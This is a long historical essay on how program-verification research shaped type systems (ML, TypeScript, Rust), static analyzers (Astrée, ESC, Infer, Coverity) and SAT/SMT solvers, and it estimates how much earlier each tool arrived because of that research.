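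Milner's soundness theorem is that if an expression is well typed, its value has the type assigned to it. The value therefore can't be "wrong", or as Milner put it, well-typed programs cannot "go wrong". A second theorem is that any program his algorithm accepts is well typed, so a program that passes the check never fails because of a type error.

The proof covers each kind of expression separately. For a function call d(e), where d has type S → T and e has type S, we assume that the theorem holds for the smaller expressions d and e. Then the value of d is a function that turns any value of type S into a value of type T, and the value of e has type S. So the value of d(e) has type T and is not "wrong".

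Type soundness is much weaker than full functional correctness. A sorting function that returns its list unsorted can pass the type check, and so can a program that never finishes. But soundness takes much less work to establish. The designer of a language proves it once, and the result covers every program written in that language, whereas full functional correctness requires a separate proof for each program.

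The theorem did not cover all of ML, because the small language had no assignment. In Milner's example of the trouble assignment can cause, a function keeps a hidden list, adds its argument to the list at each call, and returns the list. If the type checker treats the function as polymorphic, a program can call it with 2 and then with "true". The second call should return a list of truth values, but the list also contains the number 2. ML banned such definitions. Milner believed that soundness held with the ban, but he found the details unattractive and did not finish the proof.

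The idea of such a theorem was older than LCF. Martini notes that Curry proved a similar theorem in 1949 in a theory of programs, but this seems to have influenced nobody. Morris's thesis also described a type system that accepts only programs guaranteed to cause no errors, though it rejects some harmless ones. However, Milner learned the mathematics he used from Scott's work on the meaning of programs, which was also the basis of LCF. He concluded the 1978 paper by arguing that theory and proof should support the practice of type checking. When he and others later designed Standard ML, they planned from the beginning to give it a complete formal definition, which was unusual for a programming language.

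That commitment to proof may have delayed useful features in ML. Milner told Berger that the language lacked a good treatment of records because the designers "didn't understand how to prove the theorems". Changing one part of the language tended to disturb the proofs about other parts. He thought this difficulty was why people used ML less than one might have hoped, and he praised OCaml, which had evolved without a rigorous semantics.

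### TypeScript and the demand for soundness

TypeScript shows that a type system can do well without being sound. Microsoft released it in 2012 to add type checking to JavaScript, the language of web pages, because large JavaScript programs were hard to maintain. The team's published design goals exclude a sound or provably correct type system in favor of a balance between correctness and productivity.

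For example, a TypeScript program can give a list of numbers a second name, with the type "list of numbers or strings". If the program then adds a string using the second name, the list contains a string even though the first name's type allows only numbers. This is very close to the fault that Milner banned from ML. The TypeScript team accepted such gaps because closing them would have meant rejecting a lot of ordinary JavaScript.

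TypeScript still infers many types and supports polymorphic functions. One likely route for these ideas is C#, whose chief designer, Anders Hejlsberg, also led the work on TypeScript. Gordon lists C# and Java among the languages whose type systems adopted and extended Milner's theory. TypeScript therefore probably owes something to LCF, but it was built to meet engineering demand, and its users evidently find its type checker useful even though it is unsound.

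Verification ambitions deserve more credit for soundness proofs than for basic type checking. People who cared about proof developed soundness proofs and kept working on them when the details became tedious. Curry's and Morris's work suggests that logicians and language theorists would have reached similar theorems eventually, so the ambitions sped up the work, possibly by a decade or more, but were not necessary for it. The practical value of the proofs is hard to separate from that of the type checkers, and TypeScript suggests that it is modest for everyday software. It is larger where a type error could let an attacker in or where, as in LCF, everything else depends on the types.

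### Rust and ownership types

Rust is stricter. Every value has one owner, and the program frees the value's memory when the owner goes out of scope. If a function takes ownership of a list, the compiler rejects any later use of it by the caller. A function can instead borrow the list, but while it can change the list, no other part of the program can read or change it. These rules prevent a program from using memory that it has already freed, a common source of crashes and security holes in C and C++.

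*Influences*, the Rust project's own account of where its features came from, describes Rust as "not a particularly original language". It lists Standard ML and OCaml as sources for type inference, so that part of Rust descends directly from the command language of LCF. For memory management, it lists C++ and two research systems, Cyclone and the ML Kit.

C++'s contribution came from engineering practice. Its programmers had long used an idiom in which an object automatically releases its memory or closes its file at the end of a block of code. C++ also lets one part of a program transfer an object to another. But a C++ compiler does not reliably stop a program from keeping a pointer to memory that has been freed.

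*Region-Based Memory Management in Cyclone*, by Grossman, Morrisett and colleagues, describes Cyclone as a type-safe language derived from C, designed mainly to let programmers control memory without giving up type safety. Cyclone divides memory into regions and frees each region as a whole. A pointer's type records which region it points into, so the compiler can reject a pointer that might outlive its region, a check that C lacks.

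The need was practical, but the technique came from research on ML. *The Fascinating Influence of Cyclone* traces it to 1990s work by Mads Tofte and Jean-Pierre Talpin, which Tofte and others built into the ML Kit, a Standard ML compiler. Tofte had also worked with Milner on the formal definition of Standard ML. This is an example of an ambition contributing to a tool through the people it trained, although by then Tofte was trying to manage memory, not prove programs correct.

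Another line of descent runs through logic. *Resource Polymorphism* (2018), a proposal for adding similar features to OCaml, draws on both systems languages and linear types, which restrict how often a program may use a value. Linear types come from linear logic, in which a proof uses up its assumptions. According to the proposal, Baker started to bring the two traditions together. Linear logic came out of the study of proofs in general, so it would probably exist even if nobody had tried to verify software.

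The case that LCF contributed to Rust therefore rests on regions and the ML Kit, while C++ and the long record of memory errors in C are the best evidence that something similar would have come anyway. Engineers would almost certainly have developed the habit of giving each object one owner, but it is much less clear when they would have found a way for a compiler to enforce it. LCF seems likely to have brought that date forward, but about forty years separate it from Rust, and other people could have supplied several of the steps in between. The estimated gain ranges from almost nothing to twenty years, which is too wide to support a firm verdict.

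## Static analyzers: program proof, compilers and bug finding

Static analyzers give clearer evidence than Rust does, because some of the people who built them hoped to prove things about programs, while others only wanted to find bugs. If the second group built good tools without help from proof research, the ambition to verify whole programs was not necessary for those tools.

If a sound analyzer reports no errors, the program has none of the kind it checks for, but an unsound analyzer may have missed some. Both can raise false alarms, which are warnings about errors that can never happen.

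### From Dijkstra's proofs to interval analysis

The main theory behind sound analyzers is abstract interpretation, which Radhia and Patrick Cousot developed in Grenoble in the 1970s. Patrick Cousot, in *A Personal Historical Perspective on Abstract Interpretation*, traces it to a summer school at Marktoberdorf in 1973, where Radhia watched Edsger Dijkstra prove programs correct. Dijkstra worked backward through each program, inventing the assertions he needed. Radhia thought a computer could calculate them instead. To keep the calculation manageable, she proposed starting with intervals, which record only the lowest and highest value a variable can have. She knew intervals from numerical analysis and operations research.

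Patrick thought working forward from the start of the program would be better, but he doubted that a forward analysis would ever finish if the program contained a loop. After some false starts, they solved this by replacing any bound that kept moving with infinity, which they called widening. *History of Abstract Interpretation* (Giacobazzi and Ranzato, 2021) reproduces Radhia's handwritten notes from 1974, in which she already applied the idea to a small loop. The notes support the date, but the story about Dijkstra rests on Patrick's recollection.

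### A loop that counts to 100

One of Patrick Cousot's own examples shows why widening is needed. With the limit set to 100, the program is:

    i := 1;
    while i < 100 do
        i := i + 1

The analyzer keeps an interval for i at the point just before the test "i < 100". At first i can only be 1, so the interval is [1, 1]. After one pass i may also be 2, so the interval becomes [1, 2], and after another pass it is [1, 3]. The analyzer needs about 100 passes to reach [1, 100], which is as much work as running the program itself. A limit of two billion would take about two billion passes, and if i could grow forever, the analysis would never finish.

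With widening, the analyzer compares [1, 2] with [1, 3] and, because the upper bound is still rising, replaces it with "max", the largest integer the machine can store. It then checks whether [1, max] still holds after another pass. The loop body runs only when i is below 100, so i is in [1, 99] there, and adding 1 gives [2, 100]. Including the starting value of 1 makes this [1, 100]. Since [1, 100] lies inside [1, max], [1, max] is a loop invariant, and the programmer did not have to supply it.

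This invariant is weak. The loop stops when i is at least 100, so the analyzer can conclude only that i ends up between 100 and max. If the program then uses i to pick an element from a list of 100, the analyzer raises a false alarm.

But the check has also produced a better interval, [1, 100], which another pass leaves unchanged, so the analyzer can replace [1, max] with it. Since i must also be at least 100 when the loop stops, i is exactly 100, and the false alarm disappears. In other programs this tightening could go on for a very long time, so the Cousots added a second rule, called narrowing, to make it stop. Their first report, from 1975, had only widening. For a loop that counts past 10, it established that the variable is at least 11 at the end, but gave no upper limit.

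### What compiler builders already had

To produce faster code, compiler builders had for some years used data-flow analysis, which calculates facts about every possible run of a program. One example is constant propagation, which Gary Kildall studied in his thesis. If x is always 3 when the program reaches a certain line, the compiler can write 3 there instead of looking x up. The analysis must be right about every run, because a mistake would change what the program does. So compiler builders also needed sound analysis, whether or not they proved their methods sound.

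Constant propagation doesn't need widening. If x is 3 on both branches leading to a line, the compiler records 3. If x is 3 on one branch and 4 on the other, it records "not constant", and that entry can't change again, so the analysis soon ends. Interval analysis is harder because intervals can keep growing.

The Cousots did not know about this work when they started. They learned of it when the evaluators of their research contract brought them Kildall's thesis and a 1970 paper by Frances Allen, and other colleagues gave them more papers. Patrick recalls that at first they feared "these guys had invented everything before us". But none of the papers had widening, so their methods could not handle intervals. The Cousots also found errors in some of the papers, whereas they had a general proof that their own method was sound.

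Peter Naur had come close to the basic idea in 1965. He checked types in Algol programs with a "pseudo-evaluation", which goes through an expression as if running it, but with descriptions of types in place of values. In 1975 a report by John Kam and Jeffrey Ullman gave data-flow analysis a general mathematical framework. Giacobazzi and Ranzato write that the framework, like abstract interpretation, was meant to replace a collection of one-off methods. The Cousots regarded the framework as a special case of their theory.

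This is good evidence that much of the theory would have appeared without any interest in program proof. Before 1973, the Cousots had worked on parsers, which compilers use to work out a program's grammatical structure. However, some of the other papers they received came from people interested in proof. Michel Sintzoff, for example, wanted to verify that a module matched its logical specification.

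### Astrée and the Airbus flight-control software

Abstract interpretation took a long time to become useful. *Abstract Interpretation* (Cousot, 2017) lists reactions to the first seminar in Grenoble, including "This will have applications in hundred years". Compiler builders mostly stayed with data-flow methods, which were efficient and suited their existing software. But the earliest industrial use of abstract interpretation was in an Ada compiler with interval analysis, which Jean Ichbiah's company Alsys built between 1980 and 1987. During his military service, Patrick Cousot had worked with Ichbiah.

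The Cousots spent much of the 1980s on the theory of program proof and returned to static analysis around 1990. Patrick Cousot thinks some of the proof work later helped them, because their analyzer handles loops using one of the methods they had studied. Even so, this may be a small example of the ambition to prove programs correct delaying a useful tool.

Demand for sound analyzers grew after an Ariane 5 rocket failed in June 1996 because of an arithmetic overflow, in which a number becomes too large for the space reserved for it. Alain Deutsch, a former doctoral student of Patrick Cousot's, worked on the investigation and used a prototype analyzer based on abstract interpretation. In 1999 he co-founded a company to sell it under the name Polyspace. Airbus tried Polyspace but got too many false alarms, and in January 1999 one of its engineers approached Radhia Cousot at a seminar in Paris.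 The Cousots and their colleagues proposed improvements, but Polyspace's makers were reluctant to adopt them, so a team of eight, including both Cousots, built a new analyzer called Astrée.

Work on Astrée began in November 2001, and two years later Astrée proved that the Airbus A340's flight-control software has no run-time errors. According to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, the program had 132,000 lines of C, and the analysis took 1 hour and 20 minutes on an ordinary PC. The team then extended Astrée for the A380, and Airbus was using it by the end of 2004, a few months before the plane's first flight. Cousot (2007) put the A380's flight-control software at a million lines.

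Avoiding false alarms was the hard part, and Astrée raised none on the A340 program. If an analyzer raises false alarms on 1% of a program's 100,000 operations, engineers have to examine 1,000 warnings by hand. Souyris and Delmas of Airbus wrote in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* that even a small number of false alarms had to be reduced to zero. The Astrée team achieved this by specializing the analyzer. The original version accepted only C programs that never request extra memory while running and have no procedures that call themselves, restrictions that are normal for control software. The team also added methods for particular kinds of code, such as the digital filters that smooth sensor readings.

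The proof covers errors such as dividing by zero, indexing outside an array, and overflow. This is much less than full functional correctness. A program that moves the rudder the wrong way could pass unless somebody had added an assertion to rule this out.

The German company AbsInt has sold Astrée since 2009. Patrick Cousot says in his historical account that Astrée has thousands of licensed users and can analyze more than ten million lines of code in an hour.

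### What Extended Static Checking gave up

Other researchers started with a program verifier and removed the parts that were too much trouble. The clearest example is the Extended Static Checker (ESC), which a group at Digital Equipment Corporation's Palo Alto research center built in the 1990s for the language Modula-3.

*Extended Static Checking* (Detlefs, Leino and colleagues, 1998) describes a checker, ESC, that uses the same machinery as a program verifier. The programmer writes preconditions and postconditions for each procedure. For a procedure that returns a random number, the precondition might be that the argument n is positive, and the postcondition that the result is at least 0 and less than n. ESC turns the code and these conditions into logical formulas, which an automatic theorem prover tries to prove. Users of a verifier hope the proof succeeds, but users of ESC are more interested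 in the failures, because ESC turns each one into a warning about a particular line.

The designers limited ESC in three ways. They did not ask the programmer to specify what the program was for. Verifying a library for writing output would take pages of specifications about the contents of each output stream, but ESC needed little more than a statement of which procedures require a properly initialized stream. The designers also ignored some kinds of error, including arithmetic overflow. And they usually ignored what happens in a loop after the first pass, so programmers did not have to supply loop invariants.

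This last choice makes ESC unsound. Suppose the loop that counts to 100 also writes to element i of a 50-element array. The program writes out of bounds on the 51st pass. ESC in its usual mode checks only runs in which the loop body executes at most once, so it finds no error. An interval analyzer would compute that i can reach 99 inside the loop and raise an alarm. Detlefs and colleagues admitted that their method was crude but found it "remarkably effective in practice".

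They accepted these gaps because of the effort needed to close them. In *Extended Static Checking*, a ten-year retrospective, Leino compared checkers by the share of errors they catch and the effort they demand. For a procedure that multiplies matrices, the precondition that rules out overflow is complicated, and everyone who calls the procedure has to prove that it holds. Leino thought a sentence in the user manual would do just as well if overflow happened only with absurdly large inputs. Detlefs and colleagues also warned that scientists tend to spend hours or days getting a prover to accept code that nobody had doubted.

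The group tried ESC on about 20,000 lines of code, and the annotations added 13.6% to the length. ESC found few errors in mature code. In a new module that took three people two days to write, it found four errors, and testing then found two more. ESC was usually 5 to 50 times slower than the compiler, too slow to run with every compilation. By 1996 there were also hardly any Modula-3 programmers left, so the researchers started again with a version for Java.

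ESC clearly came from program verification. Its designers described their approach as adopting verification technology while "leaving behind its most quixotic goals". They credited an earlier tool, Steve German's Runcheck, as apparently the first to give up full correctness in return for more automation. Nobody could have built ESC in this form without decades of work on verifiers. But it remained a research prototype, so its dependence on that work is weak evidence about the analyzers that most programmers use.

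### Infer and separation logic

Facebook's analyzer Infer is a more important case, because thousands of programmers have used it. It came from separation logic, an extension of Hoare's logic that John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000.

Separation logic deals with a problem that pointers cause. A pointer is a variable that holds the location of a piece of memory. If x and y are pointers, they may point to the same place, so a change made through x might also change what y points to. In Hoare's original logic, a proof has to consider this possibility at every step. Separation logic adds a symbol, ∗, that rules it out:

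    x ↦ 1 ∗ y ↦ 2

This means that x points to a cell containing 1 and y points to a different cell containing 2. If the program now stores 5 through x, the result is x ↦ 5 ∗ y ↦ 2, and nothing about y needs to be proved again.

The general rule is that

    if {P} C {Q}, then {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}

In words, suppose that the code C, started in memory that fits the description P, ends in memory that fits Q. Then any description R of separate memory that was true before C ran is still true afterward, provided that C doesn't assign to variables mentioned in R. An analyzer can therefore study each procedure alone, describe only the memory it touches, and reuse that description wherever the program calls the procedure. When a programmer changes one procedure in a huge program, the analyzer doesn't have to reanalyze the whole program.

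O'Hearn and his colleagues also found a way to calculate the preconditions automatically, so programmers don't have to write them. The start-up Monoidics built an analyzer, Infer, on this work. Facebook bought the company in 2013 and released Infer as open-source software in 2015. According to Giacobazzi and Ranzato, Facebook's engineers routinely run Infer and a second analyzer, Zoncolan, on millions of lines of code.

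Giacobazzi and Ranzato describe both tools as fully based on abstract interpretation. This is compatible with Infer's origin in separation logic, because Infer describes memory with separation logic formulas and simplifies them so that its analysis of a loop terminates. Either way, Infer owes a great deal to people who wanted to prove programs correct.

### Lint, PREfix and Coverity

Many analyzers came from people who weren't trying to prove programs correct. Stephen Johnson wrote lint at Bell Labs because C compilers accepted many dubious constructions. Lint applied stricter type rules than the compilers did, which required no theory of proof. PREfix, a commercial tool for C and C++ that Bush, Pincus and Sielaff described in 2000, looked for errors that normally appear only when a program runs. It was unsound, meaning it could miss errors, and it didn't report some errors involving parallel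 tasks because they were hard to explain to users.

The best-documented case is Coverity, which began as a research project at Stanford under Dawson Engler. His doctoral thesis was about a new operating system, and operating systems are full of rules that no compiler checks. Engler, Chou and colleagues, in *System-specific static bug finding*, give an example from Linux. The system sometimes switches off interrupts, which are signals from devices that need attention, and must switch them on again afterwards. If a programmer forgets, the machine may crash. One function in Linux did the following:

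1. Switch off interrupts.
2. Ask for some memory.
3. If there is none, return 0.
4. Switch interrupts back on.
5. Return the memory.

The checker for this rule is about twenty lines long. It has two states, "on" and "off", and follows each path through the function. When there is enough memory, the state changes to "off" at step 1 and back to "on" at step 4, so the checker reports no error. When there isn't, the function returns at step 3 in the "off" state, and the checker reports an error. The checker doesn't need a precondition, a loop invariant or a description of what the function is for.

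Engler's group also looked for rules that nobody had written down. If programmers almost always call function B after function A, the exceptions are probably mistakes. But a pattern that appears only once may be a coincidence, so the tool ranks each possible rule by the score

    z = (S − N·p₀) / √(N·p₀·(1 − p₀))

where N is the number of times the rule could apply, S is the number of times the code follows it, and p₀ is the chance of following it by coincidence. Suppose that p₀ is 0.9. A rule that the code follows 990 times out of 1,000 gets a score of about 9.5, while a rule that it follows once out of once gets about 0.3. The ten exceptions to the well-supported rule go to the top of the list. This method comes from statistics and can't prove anything, but it often works. A simpler check looked for code that uses a pointer and only afterwards tests whether the pointer is valid. It found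 102 bugs in Linux, with 4 false alarms.

Coverity was unsound by design. In *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, Bessey, Block and colleagues (2010) write that the aim was to find as many serious bugs as possible with few false alarms. The tool could skip a function, or even a whole file, that caused trouble. The developers tried to keep false alarms below 20% for their established checks, because above 30% people start to ignore the tool. They also dropped some checks that worked well but produced warnings users couldn't understand. Deliberate unsoundness was still controversial among researchers around 2000.

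Customers did not seem to mind. Coverity had about 100 of them by 2006 and about 700 by December 2009, with more than a billion lines of code between them. Chou (2011), in *Static Analysis Tools in Industry*, reported more than 1,100 customers and 100,000 users as of mid-2011. These are the company's own figures, but they are far higher than anything ESC achieved.

### Whether the bug finders borrowed from proof research

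Some parts of Coverity are connected to proof research, although the tool as a whole looks independent of it. Bug finders that follow paths often report errors on paths that no run could take. For example, a path may require x to be 0 at one test and not 0 at a later test, although x hasn't changed in between. Chou listed several methods that Coverity used to discard such paths, including one based on a SAT solver and one that tracks intervals of integers. Intervals were already common in numerical analysis, so the interval method need not have come from the Cousots. Chou also listed abstract interpretation among the technologies that Coverity did not use much.

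The order of events suggests that these methods were helpful but not essential. The Stanford system began to recognize some impossible paths only towards the end of the project, and Bessey and colleagues write that even their first, primitive analysis found hundreds of errors. Without the borrowed methods, Coverity would have raised more false alarms and probably sold fewer copies, but it would still have found many bugs.

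Engler knew about more ambitious verification methods, because his group also worked on model checking, which explores all the states a system can reach. His knowledge of operating systems still seems to have mattered more, since the rules came from it.

Ideas also moved in the other direction. ESC's designers wanted it to feel like lint or a type checker. They borrowed a version of the Cousots' method to infer loop invariants, but later decided they could do without them. The Astrée team wrote its analyzer in OCaml, a descendant of Milner's ML.

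### Sound analyzers without the ambition

Sound analysis would have existed without the hope of fully correct software, because compilers needed it. Analysis precise enough to verify a whole flight-control program might have come later, because compiler builders had little reason to pursue difficult cases. When a compiler fails to establish a fact, it just produces slightly slower code, whereas for Airbus each such failure meant another false alarm.

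Someone else would probably have found widening no more than ten years later, though this delay is the hardest thing to estimate. The idea is simple, compiler builders had reasons to want intervals, and anyone who tried to calculate them for a loop would have run into the problem widening solves. But Astrée also depended on 25 years of theory and on people trained in it. If engineers had started from ordinary data-flow analysis after the Ariane accident, they would still have had much of this work to do.

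The ambition may have brought tools like Astrée forward by about ten years, with a plausible range of three to twenty. This assumes that Dijkstra's proofs set Radhia Cousot on her path, and that she and Patrick would otherwise have stayed with parsers and compilers. If they would have come to intervals through compiler work anyway, the gain could be close to zero. The benefit is also concentrated in a small part of the software industry, but one where a single missed overflow can destroy a rocket.

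### Bug finders without the ambition

For most bug finders, the redundancy answer fits best. Lint needed nothing from proof research, and Coverity needed very little. Both came from people who worked with large systems and were tired of their bugs. A lack of computing power probably delayed these tools more than a lack of theory did, since Coverity's customers typically gave it 12 hours a night to analyze millions of lines of code. Grand verification ambitions may have brought such tools forward by a year or two at most, by helping them remove false alarms.

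Infer is the exception, because nobody without an interest in proof was likely to invent separation logic, on which it is based. Without that interest, Infer in its present form might never have appeared. It should still be credited only with what it adds to the alternatives, and Coverity was already finding many of the same kinds of memory error ten years earlier. Infer is not entirely replaceable, because one analyzer rarely finds everything that another does, as Bessey and colleagues point out. But if Facebook had been unable to buy Monoidics, it would probably have bought or built a different bug finder, and its programmers would have missed some of the errors that Infer catches.

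## SAT and SMT solvers: logic, program proof and chip design

Coverity's SAT solver was a small part of a large tool, where it helped discard impossible paths. Other tools rely mainly on their solvers. SAT and SMT solvers now check chip designs, generate tests for software and find security holes. An SMT solver usually contains a SAT solver, but SAT solving began with logicians and matured in chip design, while SMT solving began in projects to prove programs correct.

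### How a SAT solver searches

A SAT solver normally receives its formula as a list of clauses, each of which is a set of alternatives joined by "or". To satisfy the formula, an assignment must make at least one alternative true in every clause. Here is a tiny formula with two clauses:

    (not a or b) and (not a or not b)

In backtracking search, the solver picks a variable and guesses a value, say a = true. "Not a" is now false, so the first clause can hold only if b is true, and the second only if b is false. This is a contradiction, so the guess was wrong. The solver goes back and tries a = false, which makes both clauses true whatever b is.

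With clause learning, the solver also adds "not a" to the formula as a new clause, because the contradiction followed from a = true alone. This helps little here, since the search is nearly over, but suppose the formula has 20 other variables and the solver has guessed values for all of them before it reaches a. Whenever it later revises those guesses, plain backtracking may try a = true again and fail for the same reason. This could happen once for each combination of the 20 values, or about a million times. The new clause prevents these repeated failures. The solver can also jump back past all 20 guesses at once, since none of them contributed to the contradiction.

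No known method is fast on every formula. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that such a method would also quickly solve every other problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Whether one exists is the P versus NP question, which remains open. Many researchers believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that no such method exists and says that even formulas with three alternatives per clause need exponential time in the worst case. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026, as The New York Times reported in *How AI Just Blew Up a Key Tenet of Computer Science*. By then, SAT solvers had been useful for about 25 years, because formulas from real circuits and programs are usually much easier than the worst case. According to Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues (2023), in *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, the standard explanation is that solvers exploit hidden structure in these formulas.

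### Davis, Putnam and the National Security Agency

Backtracking solvers descend from work by two American logicians, Martin Davis and Hilary Putnam, who were mainly interested in Hilbert's tenth problem. The problem asks for a method of deciding whether any given polynomial equation has a whole-number solution, and they hoped to prove that no such method exists. Davis (2007), in *SAT*, recalled that they made some progress on it in 1957 and wanted to spend the next summer working on it together in Connecticut.

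They didn't believe anyone would pay for such a long shot, so they wrote a proposal on proving theorems in first-order logic, which can express statements about "all" and "some" objects. It was too late to apply to the usual funders, and on a tip they sent it to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking and eavesdropping agency. The NSA agreed to pay if they dropped first-order logic, worked only on satisfiability, and didn't mention the agency in their report. The report they submitted at the end of the summer of 1958 contained all the procedures that went into their later algorithms.

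In 1959 the Air Force supported Davis and Putnam, again on the basis of a proposal about theorem proving. They spent the summer working hard on Hilbert's problem and then, in Davis's words, "hastily concocted" a theorem-proving procedure from the previous year's results. The procedure, published in 1960 as *A Computing Procedure for Quantification Theory*, turns a first-order statement into a series of increasingly long formulas without "all" or "some", and tests each for satisfiability. Earlier programs had stalled at the testing step. P. C. Gilmore's ran for 21 minutes on an IBM 704 without settling a formula that Davis and Putnam's method settled by hand in 30 minutes.

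Their method removed one variable at a time. To remove b from the formula above, it merges the two clauses and cancels b against "not b", which leaves "not a". But if b appears in ten clauses and "not b" in ten others, merging every pair can produce 100 new clauses. Davis moved to New York University, where two student programmers, Donald Loveland and George Logemann, implemented the method, but the program ran out of memory. They replaced the merging with guessing and backtracking. The result, published in 1962, is the DPLL algorithm, named after all four men. Clause learning later brought back merging in a more selective form, since a solver can derive the clauses it learns by merging existing ones.

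None of this came from a wish to prove programs correct. The 1960 paper gives its goal as finding mathematical theorems by computation, a hope it traces to Leibniz, and Floyd published his method for proving programs correct seven years later. The NSA may have steered Davis and Putnam towards satisfiability more than their own plans did, although Davis doesn't explain why the agency was interested in it. The Air Force contract is misleading on its own, because it suggests that the two men spent the summer of 1959 on theorem proving.

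### Chips as formulas

Chip design suits SAT solvers because every wire in a digital circuit is either on or off. The electrical engineer Sharad Malik gives a small example in the slides for Malik's talk *Boolean Satisfiability*. One gate computes d = (a or b), and a second computes e = (c and d). The second gate becomes three clauses:

    (not c or not d or e) and (c or not e) and (d or not e)

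The first clause means that if c and d are both true, e must be true. The other two mean that e can't be true unless c and d both are. If an engineer adds similar clauses for the first gate, plus the single-variable clause "e", the formula is satisfiable exactly when some input makes the circuit's output true.

Chip manufacturers need answers to questions like this when they test for defects. Suppose a defect holds one wire permanently off. To detect it, a tester needs an input for which the good chip and the defective chip produce different outputs. An engineer can describe both chips in clauses and require their outputs to differ. The solver then either finds such an input or proves that no test can reveal the defect.

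In 1996 this was one of the main reasons for building GRASP, the solver that made clause learning prominent. Marques Silva and Sakallah (1996) also mentioned timing analysis and logic verification in *GRASP*, and they tested their solver on many problems from chip testing. Marques Silva worked at a laboratory of Cadence, which sells chip-design software. The two researchers took the basic search from Davis and Putnam. They acknowledged that AI researchers had studied ways of jumping back over irrelevant guesses, but considered their own analysis of contradictions to be different. GRASP beat two recent solvers on most of the problems.

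Clause learning would probably have reached SAT solvers around that time even without GRASP. Malik cites a 1997 paper in which Bayardo and Schrag applied similar techniques to real-world SAT problems. They took the techniques from constraint satisfaction, a branch of AI that deals with problems such as scheduling.

### Chaff and the growth in problem size

In 2001, a team that included Malik and was based mainly in Princeton's electrical engineering department presented the solver Chaff at the Design Automation Conference, a meeting about chip-design software (Moskewicz, Madigan and colleagues, 2001, *Chaff*). On difficult problems, Chaff was 10 to 100 times faster than other solvers, including GRASP.

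Much of the gain came from doing less bookkeeping. A clause with five alternatives can force a value only when four of them have become false. Chaff therefore watches two of the five and doesn't check the clause until one of those two becomes false. Backtracking takes very little computation because Chaff doesn't have to update these watches.

Chaff also had a simpler way to choose the next variable. Earlier solvers often looked for the guess that would satisfy the most clauses, which meant repeatedly examining large parts of the formula. Chaff counted how often each variable and its negation appeared, and added to those counts when they appeared in a newly learned clause. It periodically divided all the counts by a constant so that recent contradictions mattered most. This kept the search in one region of the problem, where the clauses it had just learned were likely to be useful.

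A timeline in Malik's *The Quest for Efficient Boolean Satisfiability Solvers* shows how quickly the manageable problems grew:

| Year | Method | Approximate number of variables |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Binary decision diagrams | 100 |
| 1992 | GSAT | 300 |
| 1996 | GRASP | 1,000 |
| 2001 | Chaff | 10,000 |

These figures are rough, and the number of variables is a poor guide to difficulty. In its first major success, Chaff took three hours to solve a formula with one million variables and four million clauses, which described 14 clock cycles of an industrial processor.

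Better algorithms contributed more to this progress than faster computers did. Fichte and colleagues describe a contest that compared the two by running 20-year-old solvers on new computers and modern solvers on 20-year-old computers.

### Whether SAT solvers owed anything to program proof

The best argument for crediting verification research is that it supplied some of the problems for SAT solvers to work on. The processor formula came from bounded model checking, a formal method that searches for violations of a stated property within a fixed number of steps. Fichte and colleagues write that this technique produced many of the challenging formulas that drew attention to SAT solving. In 2009, the computer-aided verification community gave the creators of GRASP and Chaff an award.

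However, the chip companies that used it wanted to find mistakes before manufacturing, and would have wanted this even if nobody had hoped to prove software correct. Malik calls electronic design automation the "primary driver and main beneficiary" of SAT solving, and software verification "the next frontier". He is an electrical engineer and may favor his own field, but the authors' employers, the test problems and the conference where Chaff appeared all support his claim.

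The program verifiers of the 1970s had to search through many combinations of cases, so their builders had a good reason to improve SAT solving. Yet the big improvements came in the 1990s from chip designers and AI researchers. The redundancy answer therefore fits SAT solvers well. Without the ambition to verify software, they would probably have arrived within a year or two of when they did.

### Combining solvers for different kinds of data

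Formulas about programs involve numbers, arrays and lists as well as true-or-false variables. A solver for one kind of data usually can't deal with the others. For example, can these three statements all be true?

    x ≤ y,    y ≤ x,    f(x) ≠ f(y)

Here f is a function about which we know only that equal inputs give equal outputs. An arithmetic solver understands "≤" but knows nothing about f. An equality solver understands f but not "≤". Greg Nelson and Derek Oppen found a way for the two to cooperate:

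1. The arithmetic solver receives x ≤ y and y ≤ x, and the equality solver receives f(x) ≠ f(y). Neither finds a contradiction in its own part.
2. The arithmetic solver deduces that x = y and passes this on.
3. The equality solver deduces that f(x) = f(y), which contradicts f(x) ≠ f(y).

So the three statements can't all be true. If a term mixes two kinds of data, such as f(x + 1), the method first names the inner part g. The arithmetic solver then gets g = x + 1, and the equality solver gets f(g).

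Nelson and Oppen (1979), in *Simplification by Cooperating Decision Procedures*, also proved that the solvers need to exchange only equalities between variables, as long as they share no symbols apart from "=" and the ordinary logical ones. The arithmetic solver may have the constraint y ≤ x + 5, but the equality solver could not use it.

In one of their examples, three solvers pass equalities back and forth. The assumptions are that x ≤ y, that y is at most x plus the first element of the pair (0, x), that some property P is true of h(x) − h(y), and that P is false of 0. The list solver deduces that the first element is 0. The arithmetic solver then deduces that x = y, the equality solver that h(x) = h(y), and the arithmetic solver that h(x) − h(y) = 0. The equality solver now has P both true and false of 0, which is a contradiction.

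Sometimes a solver can deduce only that one of several equalities holds. If y is 1, z is 2 and x is a whole number from 1 to 2, then x equals either y or z, but nothing determines which. The combined solver has to try both. With many such choices, it faces the same kind of search as a SAT solver.

Nelson and Oppen's method also could not include a complete solver for whole numbers with both addition and multiplication, because Yuri Matiyasevich had proved that none can exist. His proof completed the work on Hilbert's tenth problem, to which Davis and Putnam had contributed.

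### Program verification at Stanford and SRI

Nelson and Oppen built their program for the Stanford Pascal Verifier, an interactive system for reasoning about Pascal programs. Robert Shostak developed a rival method at SRI, a research institute near Stanford. *Deciding Combinations of Theories* (Shostak 1984) describes a single procedure that solves each equation for one of its terms and substitutes the result elsewhere. For example, it turns 3x + 2y = 2x + 4 into x = −2y + 4. This made it easier to add new kinds of data, if their equations could be solved this way. Shostak reported that a major verification project had used the procedure intensively for several months.

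Several later verification systems used Shostak's method. Ruess and Shankar (2001) wrote in *Deconstructing Shostak* that his algorithm and every published variant were incomplete, so they could fail to prove some true formulas. The method was by then nearly two decades old.

Shostak's work shows that combined solvers did not depend on Nelson and Oppen. Both groups wanted to verify programs, however, so his work does not show that such solvers could have been developed without that ambition.

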